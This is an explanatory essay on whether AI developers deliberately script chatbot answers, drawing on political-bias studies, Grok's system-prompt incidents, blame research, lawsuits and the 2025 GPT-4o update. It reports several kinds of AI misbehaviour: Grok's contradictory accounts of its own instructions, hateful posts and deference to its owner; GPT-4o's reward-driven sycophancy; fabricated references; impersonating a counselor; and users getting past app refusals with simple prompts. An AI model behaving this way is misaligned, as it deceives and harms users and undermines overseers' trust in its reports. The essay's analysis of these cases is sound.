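When the request had no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan questions. When it began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. Beginning with "As a progressive Democrat" raised the share only to between 85 and 93 percent.

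Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models already assumed a left-leaning questioner. They asked the models to describe the person who was probably asking, and 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked which answer that person wanted to hear. When the prompt included no introduction, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent.

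The phrase "as a conservative Republican" could work as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes to the shift. They argue that it isn't the only cause, because the models predicted that the questioner wanted the Democratic answer even when the request contained no such cue, and because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right. The second argument is weak, since there were only six models and one that starts further left has more room to move right. The answers still leaned left for less academic audiences, moving only slightly to the right when the questioner was a retiree or an "ordinary American". The researchers call the lean real under the usual test conditions, but not a fixed property of the model.

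Developers are unlikely to have scripted left-wing opinions that reverse whenever a Republican asks. Post-training on ratings is a more likely cause, because people tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them.

Rankings of models also depend on the test. Vetto, an AI testing company, had a simulated user hold conversations of 26 to 30 messages with each of five models and scored how neutral the models stayed. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30 percent. In the Post's test, Gemini had been by far the most balanced. It may present both sides well in a single answer but have trouble staying neutral under pressure.

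### Possible sources of a slant

Training text is the obvious candidate for the source of the slant, because it could explain why rival companies in the United States and China produce models that lean the same way. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia. Grok and Arya probably learned from much the same web pages as other chatbots, and The Decoder suggests that Grok may even have been trained on other chatbots' answers.

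But models' political slants differed early on. *AI language models are rife with political biases* (updategamers, 2023) describes research in which researchers at three universities tested 14 models. They found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-libertarian and Meta's LLaMA was the most right-wing authoritarian. LLaMA was a raw model, so post-training may account for some of the difference.

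Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on post-training in *Hidden Persuaders*. They had 18 models vote in a simulated US presidential election, and the models preferred the Democratic nominee. When they compared raw models with their post-trained versions on questions about the candidates' policies, the post-trained versions leaned further toward the Democrat. So something companies do after pretraining adds to the slant. The cause could be the raters' own politics, the example answers, or a side effect of training the model to be polite and inoffensive. The comparison can't show whether anyone meant to favor a party.

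The researcher David Rozado deliberately trained models on politically slanted material and concluded, as quoted in Mind Matters (2024), that this takes only modest computing power and "a low volume of customized training data". A company could therefore slant its chatbot on purpose, but his work doesn't show that OpenAI or Google did.

Written policies are the least likely source of political slant at most companies, because the published ones call for balance. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care, contrary to what OpenAI has publicly said it wants. A secret policy could differ from the public one, but no secret policy favoring a party seems to have surfaced at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

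ChatGPT's system prompt can't have caused GPT-5.5's slant, because the Post queried the model without using the app. xAI's written instructions to Grok, however, did change the politics of its answers.

### Grok's instructions in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction had affected Grok's answers. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed a recent hire from OpenAI who had changed the prompt without asking anyone and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction after complaints.

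People who thought somebody at xAI had told Grok to protect Musk were right. The employee who added the line to Grok's instructions wanted roughly the effect it had. Whether "the developers" wanted it depends on whether one employee counts. By Babuschkin's account, management did not intend it, but one person could rewrite the instructions for everybody's chatbot.

In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics and got a reply about South Africa. Another user got a similar reply after asking how many times HBO had changed its name. "Oh my god Elon programmed Grok to talk about white genocide," one user wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok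 instructed by creators*.

xAI's explanation confirmed much of this. It stated that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised more checks and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that it made the prompt public. But it never disclosed the wording of the change or who had made it, so nothing published supports the claim that Musk did it himself.

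Somebody therefore wrote an instruction about South Africa, but surely didn't intend it to affect an answer about HBO. The replies also didn't consistently support the theory. In the one about HBO, Grok wrote that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime and that it was "skeptical of both narratives". The change to the prompt made Grok bring up the topic everywhere but almost never express the intended opinion. Paul Graham, who cofounded the startup investor Y Combinator, made a good guess when he said it looked like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch".

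Grok's own explanations contradicted each other. It told Nolan and Smith (2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*) that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept "white genocide" as real. In another conversation, it denied this and blamed training data that had been given too much weight. The next day, according to eWeek, it told CNBC, "No, I wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies".

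The first explanation was closest to xAI's statement, and Grok may have been paraphrasing a prompt that was still in its context. But xAI confirmed only that there was an instruction, not Grok's account of its wording. The newsletter article *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly calls Grok an unreliable reporter. A user who asked only on the second day would have read that nobody had programmed Grok to do this.

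### What xAI wrote in July 2025

xAI attributed the February and May instructions to individuals. In July the company itself changed Grok's politics, as Musk had announced. When Grok stated in June that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix.

Two new lines then appeared in the published prompt, with instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, soon told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental".

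The New York Times measured the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API, each time adding the system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but named the left when given the July one. A version for businesses, which had none of these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

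This is the best evidence for the claims about the cause of a political slant and the intent behind it. A person wrote the lines, Musk had publicly asked for the change, and the answers changed when the lines did. But some answers moved left, which Musk had not asked for. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved right, while about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved left.

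Musk did sometimes get the exact answer he wanted. That July, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for "this idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day, Brookings reports, the answer was "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning people have too few children. All three claims seem to hold for this answer, though nobody checked the part of the control claim about side effects.

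### What followed that nobody had asked for

On 8 July, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused it that evening. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", partly blaming the people who provoked it. In 2016, users had similarly baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day.

The company published a fuller account on Friday night, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update on the evening of 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions by mistake, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, meaning that they removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behavior went away. They blamed three passages:

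- a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language, and to reflect them in the reply
- an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the second seems harmless on its own. But a reply that reflects the tone of a hateful post will be hateful too. xAI wrote that the lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. Employees had written the instructions that produced the posts, but by xAI's account nobody wanted that result. The engineers had to run experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, which suggests that developers don't always know exactly what their instructions will do.

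xAI's account deserves some suspicion. "Deprecated code" sounds like a technical fault, but what came back was plain English that somebody at xAI had once chosen. The Decoder instead blames the newer "politically incorrect" line, which xAI temporarily removed. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the first passage xAI blamed doesn't appear in its published prompt history, so a user who had read all the published prompts would have wrongly concluded that no such line existed.

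Days later, people found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Willison found no line telling it to consult Musk in the system prompt or the search tool's instructions, both of which Grok readily repeated. When he asked whom "one" should support, it ran ordinary searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments.

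Willison guessed that Grok inferred whose views to look up from the facts that xAI had made it and Musk owned xAI. On 15 July, xAI gave nearly the same explanation, saying that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had written to align itself with the company. A hidden instruction can't be ruled out, because the prompt history was incomplete, as the antisemitic posts had shown. But an instruction to follow Musk wouldn't explain why Grok once searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

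xAI's remedy was more writing. It added a line requiring that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another new passage dealt with a stranger problem. When users asked for Grok's surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about its own scandal and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) records that xAI told Grok not to search in such cases, and later had to add the words "even when asked".

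### Grok and the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, Grok again gave answers that suited its owner's politics. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Both could search the web. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of its 1,038 major-party picks (92 percent), while GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,111 (97 percent). It also reports that Grok refused 375 times and GPT 313 times.

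Neither model followed local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

Grok's picks depended heavily on search, although these results look like two opposite settings. Its search results included posts on X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because this version of the test changed two things at once, the refusals can't all be attributed to the missing search results. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot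 d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports a smaller check without web access, in which Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases.

So the partisanship may have come largely from the web pages. This leaves open why Grok searched where it did. It may have learned to prefer those sources, or its maker, by then called SpaceXAI, may have told it to. Convovo noticed extra, normally invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests, so written instructions may have played a part. SpaceXAI didn't respond in time for the first report on the study.

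### Current accusations and the companies' replies

American conservatives make most of the accusations of deliberate bias. In 2026 the Media Research Center, a right-leaning watchdog, complained to Fox News that chatbots rely on left-wing media. Its vice president Dan Schneider said AI shouldn't be "a weapon used to advance a narrow political agenda", which implies that someone is using it that way.

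The article's examples are less clear. Fox asked three chatbots for the latest news about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and objected that they largely left out its report about his crude old Reddit posts. But ChatGPT did mention the posts, and a search tool can easily miss a story that is a few days old. ChatGPT also warned a writer that publishing in the New York Post would damage her standing in academic circles, which may reflect bias in the model or be a fair prediction about academics.

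Google told Fox that Gemini "is designed to offer neutral responses" that favor no ideology or candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply. All three responded to the Washington Post. Google and OpenAI could not reproduce the Post's findings, and Anthropic said it tests for bias before every launch. SpaceX (which now offers Grok), DeepSeek and Gab didn't respond.

OpenAI replied to Convovo's study that an API test demanding a recommendation doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which refuses to answer the same question. This is true and matters to voters. But it also suggests that OpenAI arranged the app's restraint, while the model may have learned the underlying political lean. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in further tests, Parikh got past the refusals in both companies' apps with simple prompts, and that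 the recommendations largely matched those from the API.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published studies that purport to show their models aren't ideologically biased. Hall calls the studies serious but objects that both companies used their own models as judges. His team found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and a model may fail to detect a slant it shares.

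## How the belief changes who is blamed

After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Musk partly blamed the users who had provoked it, and xAI blamed old instructions that an update had restored by mistake. Anyone who thinks developers script a chatbot's answers would reject both explanations, because they would assume an xAI employee had written the praise. People who hold this belief can blame every offensive or harmful answer on the person they think wrote it, which is easier than blaming a company for failing to foresee something.

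### How people decide whom to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, break blame down into a series of questions. People blame somebody only if they think that an event violated a norm and that a person or group caused it. They then ask whether the person acted intentionally, and the answer determines what they ask next:

- If the act was intentional, what were the reasons? A person with a good justification gets little blame, and a person without one gets the most.
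- If it was unintentional, should the person have prevented it, and could they have?

Each of the three claims in the scripting belief answers one of these questions. The cause claim is that a person caused the answer, and the intent claim is that the person did so intentionally. The control claim matters most for unintentional harm, because developers who could change any answer precisely could also have prevented any bad one. Someone who believes all three claims will therefore tend to blame the developers for nearly every bad answer.

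ChatGPT produced a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been found guilty of bribery. If an OpenAI employee wrote that statement, it would be hard to justify. If the model generated it, OpenAI may still deserve blame, but explaining why takes longer because people have to ask what the company should and could have done. OpenAI surely had some duty to people whose names its product might mention. It couldn't check every possible sentence about every person, but it could warn users about such errors or block a name after a complaint, as it apparently did with Hood's.

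Malle and colleagues also argue that public blame needs evidence. A person can say something is just wrong without giving a reason, but can't reasonably say somebody deserves blame and refuse to explain why. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* adds that communities set such standards because blame can harm the critic, the accused and everyone else. Outsiders seldom have good evidence of how a chatbot came to give a particular answer. People who believe the answers are scripted can skip this problem, because they take the answer itself as proof of what a developer did.

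People also call some side effects intentional when nobody was aiming at them. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment, and he replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants the profits. Eighty-two percent of the people who read this version said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the program helps the environment and the chairman cares just as little, but 77 percent of its readers said he did not help it intentionally.

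Knobe got a similar result with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of enemy fire while caring only about capturing a hill. Across both stories, people rated blame for the harm at 4.8 on average and praise for the help at 1.4, on scales from 0 to 6. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of this research, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups.

This suggests that a user who complains that a company "did it on purpose" may mean only that the company knew its chatbot would hurt people and released it anyway. That accusation is weaker than saying an employee wrote the answer, and it is probably true more often. But Knobe's chairman knew exactly what harm would follow. An AI company usually knows that some answers will be harmful without knowing which ones, and these experiments don't show whether people would call such harm intentional.

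### A machine that only follows its programming

Nobody seems to have directly measured how the scripting belief affects blame for a chatbot's answers. The nearest evidence is in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first study's story, a company's AI system rejects a job applicant named Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's system classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient, and after an eight-hour wait Taylor either gets medication or dies. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the organization using it deserved, and explained their ratings.

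Lima and colleagues sorted 993 usable explanations of how much people blamed the machine into four overlapping categories. In the largest, with 443 answers, people mentioned the system's programming or the humans who developed it. These people blamed the machine about 1.0 point less than others did and the developer about 0.5 points more, after adjustment for the other categories and the details of the story. This is consistent with the belief that a machine does only what somebody programmed it to do.

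However, the result is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. A participant who already thought it silly to blame a machine may have mentioned programming to justify a low rating. The category also combines two kinds of explanation. "AI was developed by humans" is true of every AI system, whereas the comment that the system "was just acting based on how it was programmed" is closer to the scripting belief.

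The extra blame for developers is also less consistent than the reduced blame for machines. In a separate analysis, Lima and colleagues used a word search to find explanations that mentioned the developer or the organization using the system. People who mentioned either one blamed the machine less in all three studies, but blamed the developer more only in the second.

The third study came closest to a proper test. Lima and colleagues told some of the 538 participants that the hospital's system had learned which patients to prioritize "without explicit rules" from its developer, and told the others nothing about how it had learned. Then they asked everyone whether the decision was under the developer's control, whether the system was programmed to make it, and whether the developer had explicitly programmed it. These questions are quite close to the claims about control and cause.

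The information barely changed the answers, accounting for only about 1 percent of the variation that the rest of the experiment left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.01). It also had no clear effect on blame, and Lima and colleagues dropped the condition from their main analysis. They suggest that such beliefs "may not be easily mutable". But a brief remark in a story is a weak correction, and the students who trained their own language models gave up their wrong explanations much more readily. To settle whether the scripting belief affects blame, an experiment would have to change the belief more than this one did and then measure blame.

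There is better experimental evidence that people blame a machine less when it follows instructions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US about a fictional AI system that hacks accounts at a bank. When a user told the system to hack the bank, participants gave the user about 87 points of blame out of 100 and the system about 47. When the user only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the system chose the method itself, the user got about 50 points and the system about 74. In another version, an AI system told a human to hack the bank, and participants gave the human who obeyed about 87 points.

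So obeying instructions excused the machine much more than it excused a person. If people think a chatbot obeys its developers, they would presumably blame the developers as they blamed the user who ordered the hack. This is an inference, because the instructions in this experiment came from a user.

### Whom chatbot users blame

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed 34 people two chatbot answers in each of 11 situations, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked who was responsible for the manipulative one. In one situation, the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counselor. Twenty-two participants held the company responsible, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. Some suspected the manipulation was deliberate, and one said the company was at fault for "intentionally" making the model do this.

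Participants were more divided about a list of academic references that the chatbot appeared to have fabricated, with 13 blaming the model and 11 the company. Yet a language model can generate a false license number the same way it generates a false reference, without anyone at the company writing either. People may be more likely to see a lie about who is speaking as someone's decision and a nonexistent reference as a malfunction. The sample was small and mostly young. Each kind of manipulation also appeared in only one situation, so the difference could be due to the particular examples.

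Participants in the apology study by Ashktorab and colleagues drew finer distinctions, between "the code", "the programmer" and "the company stakeholder". The scripting belief tends to merge these, because if a programmer wrote the answer on the company's orders, blaming any of the three means blaming the same people. But in a real company, an engineer may have built a filter correctly while a manager decided to release the product without testing it.

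On Character.AI, users create characters for other people to talk to. The creator writes a character's opening greeting and may add a description of how it should behave, and a language model generates the rest. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,078 posts from Reddit communities that the service's users frequent, and found no consensus on who was responsible for unwanted replies. Some users blamed the company's developers, and others blamed the character's creator. One wrote that a creator "doesn't understand how to use character.ai correctly". Others thought the person in the conversation must have provoked the reply, or that characters pick up bad habits from other users.

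The creators do write part of what a character says and many of the instructions it follows. Some warn in a character's greeting that they don't fully control what it says next. Others temporarily took their characters offline to rework them. They accepted some responsibility for the results without believing they had exact control, which is more accurate than blaming an author for every word or blaming nobody.

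Kieserman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which blame varied with the product. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, tended to blame its developers when the relationship went badly. Some public discussion of Microsoft's Tay shifted the blame from the company to the chatbot or to the people who had baited it. A customer service bot may seem like part of the company's service, so customers hold the company responsible for what it says.

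### Seeing malice where there was carelessness

The scripting belief can distort blame by leading people to see malice in what was only carelessness. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies that help explain this. The scenarios in these studies resemble a real case in which Amazon developed a hiring algorithm that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". People were generally less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice.

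In the sixth study, some participants learned about the programmers. In one version, men had founded and managed the company that developed the algorithm, 95 percent of its programmers were men, and it was known as a hostile workplace for women. In another, women had founded and managed the company, and it treated both sexes equally. The algorithm discriminated in the same way in every version. The table gives average ratings from 783 people on scales from 1 to 7.

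| Who discriminated against women | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human hiring specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from the company known for sexism | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with no information about its programmers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Learning about the sexist company made participants about as angry at the algorithm as they were at the human. But participants weren't told that the programmers had written their prejudice into the algorithm, or even that the programmers knew it discriminated. Participants may have inferred this. As Bigman and colleagues acknowledge, dislike of the company may also have influenced participants' view of everything it made.

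Some of Gemini's critics reasoned similarly when they treated Google's hiring practices as evidence that it had wanted the inaccurate images. A company's reputation is relevant evidence, since a company that is hostile to women is presumably less likely to check its software for bias against them. But that reputation is at least as good a reason to suspect neglect as to suspect a deliberate rule.

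Perceived motives also don't fully explain outrage. In their seventh study, Bigman and colleagues described the same hiring algorithm either as a humanlike judge with its own tastes or as a mathematical tool. People rated the algorithm's prejudice at about 60 out of 100 when it was described as humanlike and 46 when it was described as a tool, but average outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers think people may have been more forgiving of an algorithm that seemed human, which would have canceled out the effect of its apparent prejudice.

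Looking for a malicious author can also distract people from a company's more important failure to review changes properly. When xAI blamed individuals for the changes to Grok's instructions in February and May 2025, it gave the public someone to be angry at. But xAI was responsible for the review process that failed to stop those changes, whoever made them.

### Excusing carelessness because nobody meant it

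People can also make the opposite mistake and clear a company of all blame once it disproves malice. Suppose somebody accuses a company of programming its chatbot to insult people, and the company shows that no employee wrote the insult or wanted it. If the accusation was only of malice, it fails, even if the company released the chatbot without testing it. OpenAI's description of political biases as "bugs, not features" invites the same mistake, because it denies intent but doesn't address whether OpenAI had looked hard enough for the bugs.

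A few participants in the chatbot study by Shi and colleagues hesitated to blame anyone because they suspected that nobody had designed the behavior deliberately. One said it might be just a "technical issue". However, only a small number ended up blaming nobody.

Bigman and colleagues found a stronger hint among employees of five Norwegian technology companies. The more these employees said they knew about AI, the less outraged they were at discrimination by an algorithm, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Their outrage at discrimination by a human showed no clear relation to what they said they knew. Perhaps knowledgeable people think that an algorithm can't be motivated by prejudice. The study didn't test this, and it measured outrage at the algorithm, so the same people may have been willing to blame its developers. Still, the result suggests that teaching people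 how AI works may not automatically make them better at assigning responsibility.

In the eighth study, 225 men judged a lawsuit by women whom a technology company had declined to hire. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the company's liability at 67 when a human had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. The women's claim was intentional discrimination, which requires proof of a prejudiced motive, so the participants were arguably right to find the case weaker when an algorithm had discriminated. American law also allows some claims over practices that put women at a disadvantage without such a motive, but Bigman and colleagues didn't ask about those. They explicitly decline to call the lower outrage at algorithms irrational.

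Companies benefited little from using an algorithm instead of a human in the other studies. In one, participants evaluated two companies that hired hardly any women. They gave the company that used an algorithm a negative rating of 54 out of 100, and the one that used a human 60. In another, outrage at the company after the discrimination came to light did not clearly depend on whether it had used an algorithm or a human.

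Lima and colleagues also found little sign that people use the machine as a scapegoat. Participants who stressed the machine's part in the decision blamed it much more, but also blamed the developer slightly more (by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale). This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of blame to divide between a machine and its makers. The first distortion therefore has better support than the second, which may depend on how much the original accusation relied on a claim of malice.

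### Responsibility without intent

Both mistakes come from treating intent as the only thing that matters. If a restaurant makes its customers ill because nobody cleaned the kitchen, the owner is to blame even though nobody meant to poison them. In the theory by Malle and colleagues, people can also blame somebody for an unintentional harm that the person should and could have prevented.

Ordinary people do seem to apply this to AI developers. In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story about the hacked bank. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had not run adequate security tests, which might have revealed the problem. The table gives average ratings out of 100.

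| | The developer ignored its test results | The developer didn't test enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user asked for | Hack the bank | Make money quickly |
| Blame for the developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Blame for the user | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| Blame for the AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| How well the developer could have foreseen the harm | 80.8 | 61.7 |

Participants thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the harm, but they blamed the two developers about equally. The small difference in blame could easily be due to chance. Neither developer had wanted the hack or written an instruction to carry it out.

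The comparison doesn't show whether the developer's knowledge affects blame, because the user and the system also behaved differently in the two versions. In the version where the developer ignored test results, a malicious user ordered the crime. In the other, the user made an innocent request and the system decided on its own to hack the bank. With no criminal user in that version, participants may have blamed the developer more. A fairer test would change only what the developer knew. Even so, ratings around 80 show that people are willing to blame a developer heavily for harm it didn't intend.

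Lima and colleagues found a similar attitude when they asked how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct. Developers averaged between 4.1 and 4.4 on the scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 for the AI system. These ratings barely changed with the outcome or the explanation the system gave. People apparently think that developers have a duty to prevent harm, and that the hospital or employer using the system has much the same duty.

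A language model can produce an endless variety of answers, so its makers can't read them all in advance. A developer might therefore object that nobody can prevent harm that nobody can predict. This is a good defense against blame for one strange sentence, but a poor one when testing would have revealed a whole type of failure. A company can foresee that suicidal teenagers will talk to its chatbot, even if it can't foresee the chatbot's exact words. It can test such conversations, watch for failures after release, and respond when somebody reports one.

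Another objection is that responsibility for a chatbot is spread across so many people that no one deserves much of it. Lima and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", and suggest making several parties legally liable together, according to their obligations. For a chatbot's answer, these might include the company that trained the model, another company that added a system prompt, and a website that supplied a false statement. They could share responsibility without anyone having to identify who wrote the answer.

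Intent still affects how much blame is fair and what should happen next. Better testing might well have prevented Grok's replies about South Africa, but it wouldn't change DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan, because DeepSeek intended its model to follow the Chinese government's line. Critics who have evidence of intent should use it, but a lack of such evidence doesn't clear developers of responsibility.

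### How lawsuits plead deliberate design

Carro and Lagnado open their paper with two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after confiding in chatbots. Their families sued the chatbots' makers, Character.AI and OpenAI. Such cases depend heavily on what a company intended, but seldom on whether it intended the chatbot to give a particular answer.

Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", including a memory that carried personal details from one conversation to the next, humanlike expressions of empathy, and a strong tendency to agree with the user. They also accuse OpenAI of cutting short its safety tests to release the model before a rival Google product. They allege that OpenAI deliberately chose to build and release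 a product with those features. All of these claims could be true even if nobody at OpenAI wrote or wanted any sentence that ChatGPT sent to Raine.

An amended complaint in October 2025 focused more on OpenAI's written rules. It alleged that the company had twice loosened its rules for conversations about suicide before Raine died, and the family's lawyers presented this as intentional misconduct. The allegation still concerns rules that guide training, not scripted answers. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that Raine misused ChatGPT.

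Under strict product liability, plaintiffs can win without proving that the manufacturer was careless or meant harm. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. The Raine complaint also pleads negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

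Causation may be harder to prove than a defect. As Carro and Lagnado explain, the plaintiff normally has to show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct, and a chatbot is rarely the only influence on a person's life.

Arguing that developers scripted the answers might hurt a plaintiff's case. In the lawsuit over Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the Character.AI app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. A sentence written by an employee looks more like an expression, such as a line in a book, than a defective part. The families have a stronger argument if they say that the company designed a system likely to produce dangerous answers.

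The state lawsuits of October 2026 rely partly on a different kind of intent, the intent behind what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June. Their main accusation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. People at the company chose how to describe the product, however the chatbot's answers were produced. The complaints also say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for younger users.

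Intent matters more when plaintiffs ask for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, but its definition of malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A jury could therefore punish a company that, much like Knobe's chairman, knew about a serious danger and went ahead with its product anyway, without finding that anyone there had wanted the harm.

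## How precisely developers can control what a chatbot says

People who think of a chatbot's answer as a line of code may assume that a programmer could delete it in a minute. If the chatbot keeps giving a bad answer after the company has heard complaints, they may conclude that the company wants it to.

This argument assumes that the answer comes from something a person can find, such as a rule or a sentence, and that removing that source would leave other answers unchanged. It also assumes that the company knows about the answer and wouldn't put up with one it dislikes.

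All four can hold for a filter that blocks listed words or names. After OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" but left other names blocked, it was reasonable to conclude that OpenAI wanted the others blocked.

The argument also works fairly well for a sentence in a system prompt. If xAI had left the line protecting Elon Musk from criticism in place for months instead of removing it, outsiders could fairly have assumed that the company approved of it. But writing a sentence that works is harder than deleting one. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt of its claude.ai app "largely" fixed the problem there. But the models still had the underlying tendency, and other companies' software that connects to them directly doesn't use that prompt.

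When an answer comes from a model's weights, there is no line for the company to find and edit. The company can train the model again, but training on one kind of answer tends to change others.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and rash decisions.

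OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against this. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favored flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

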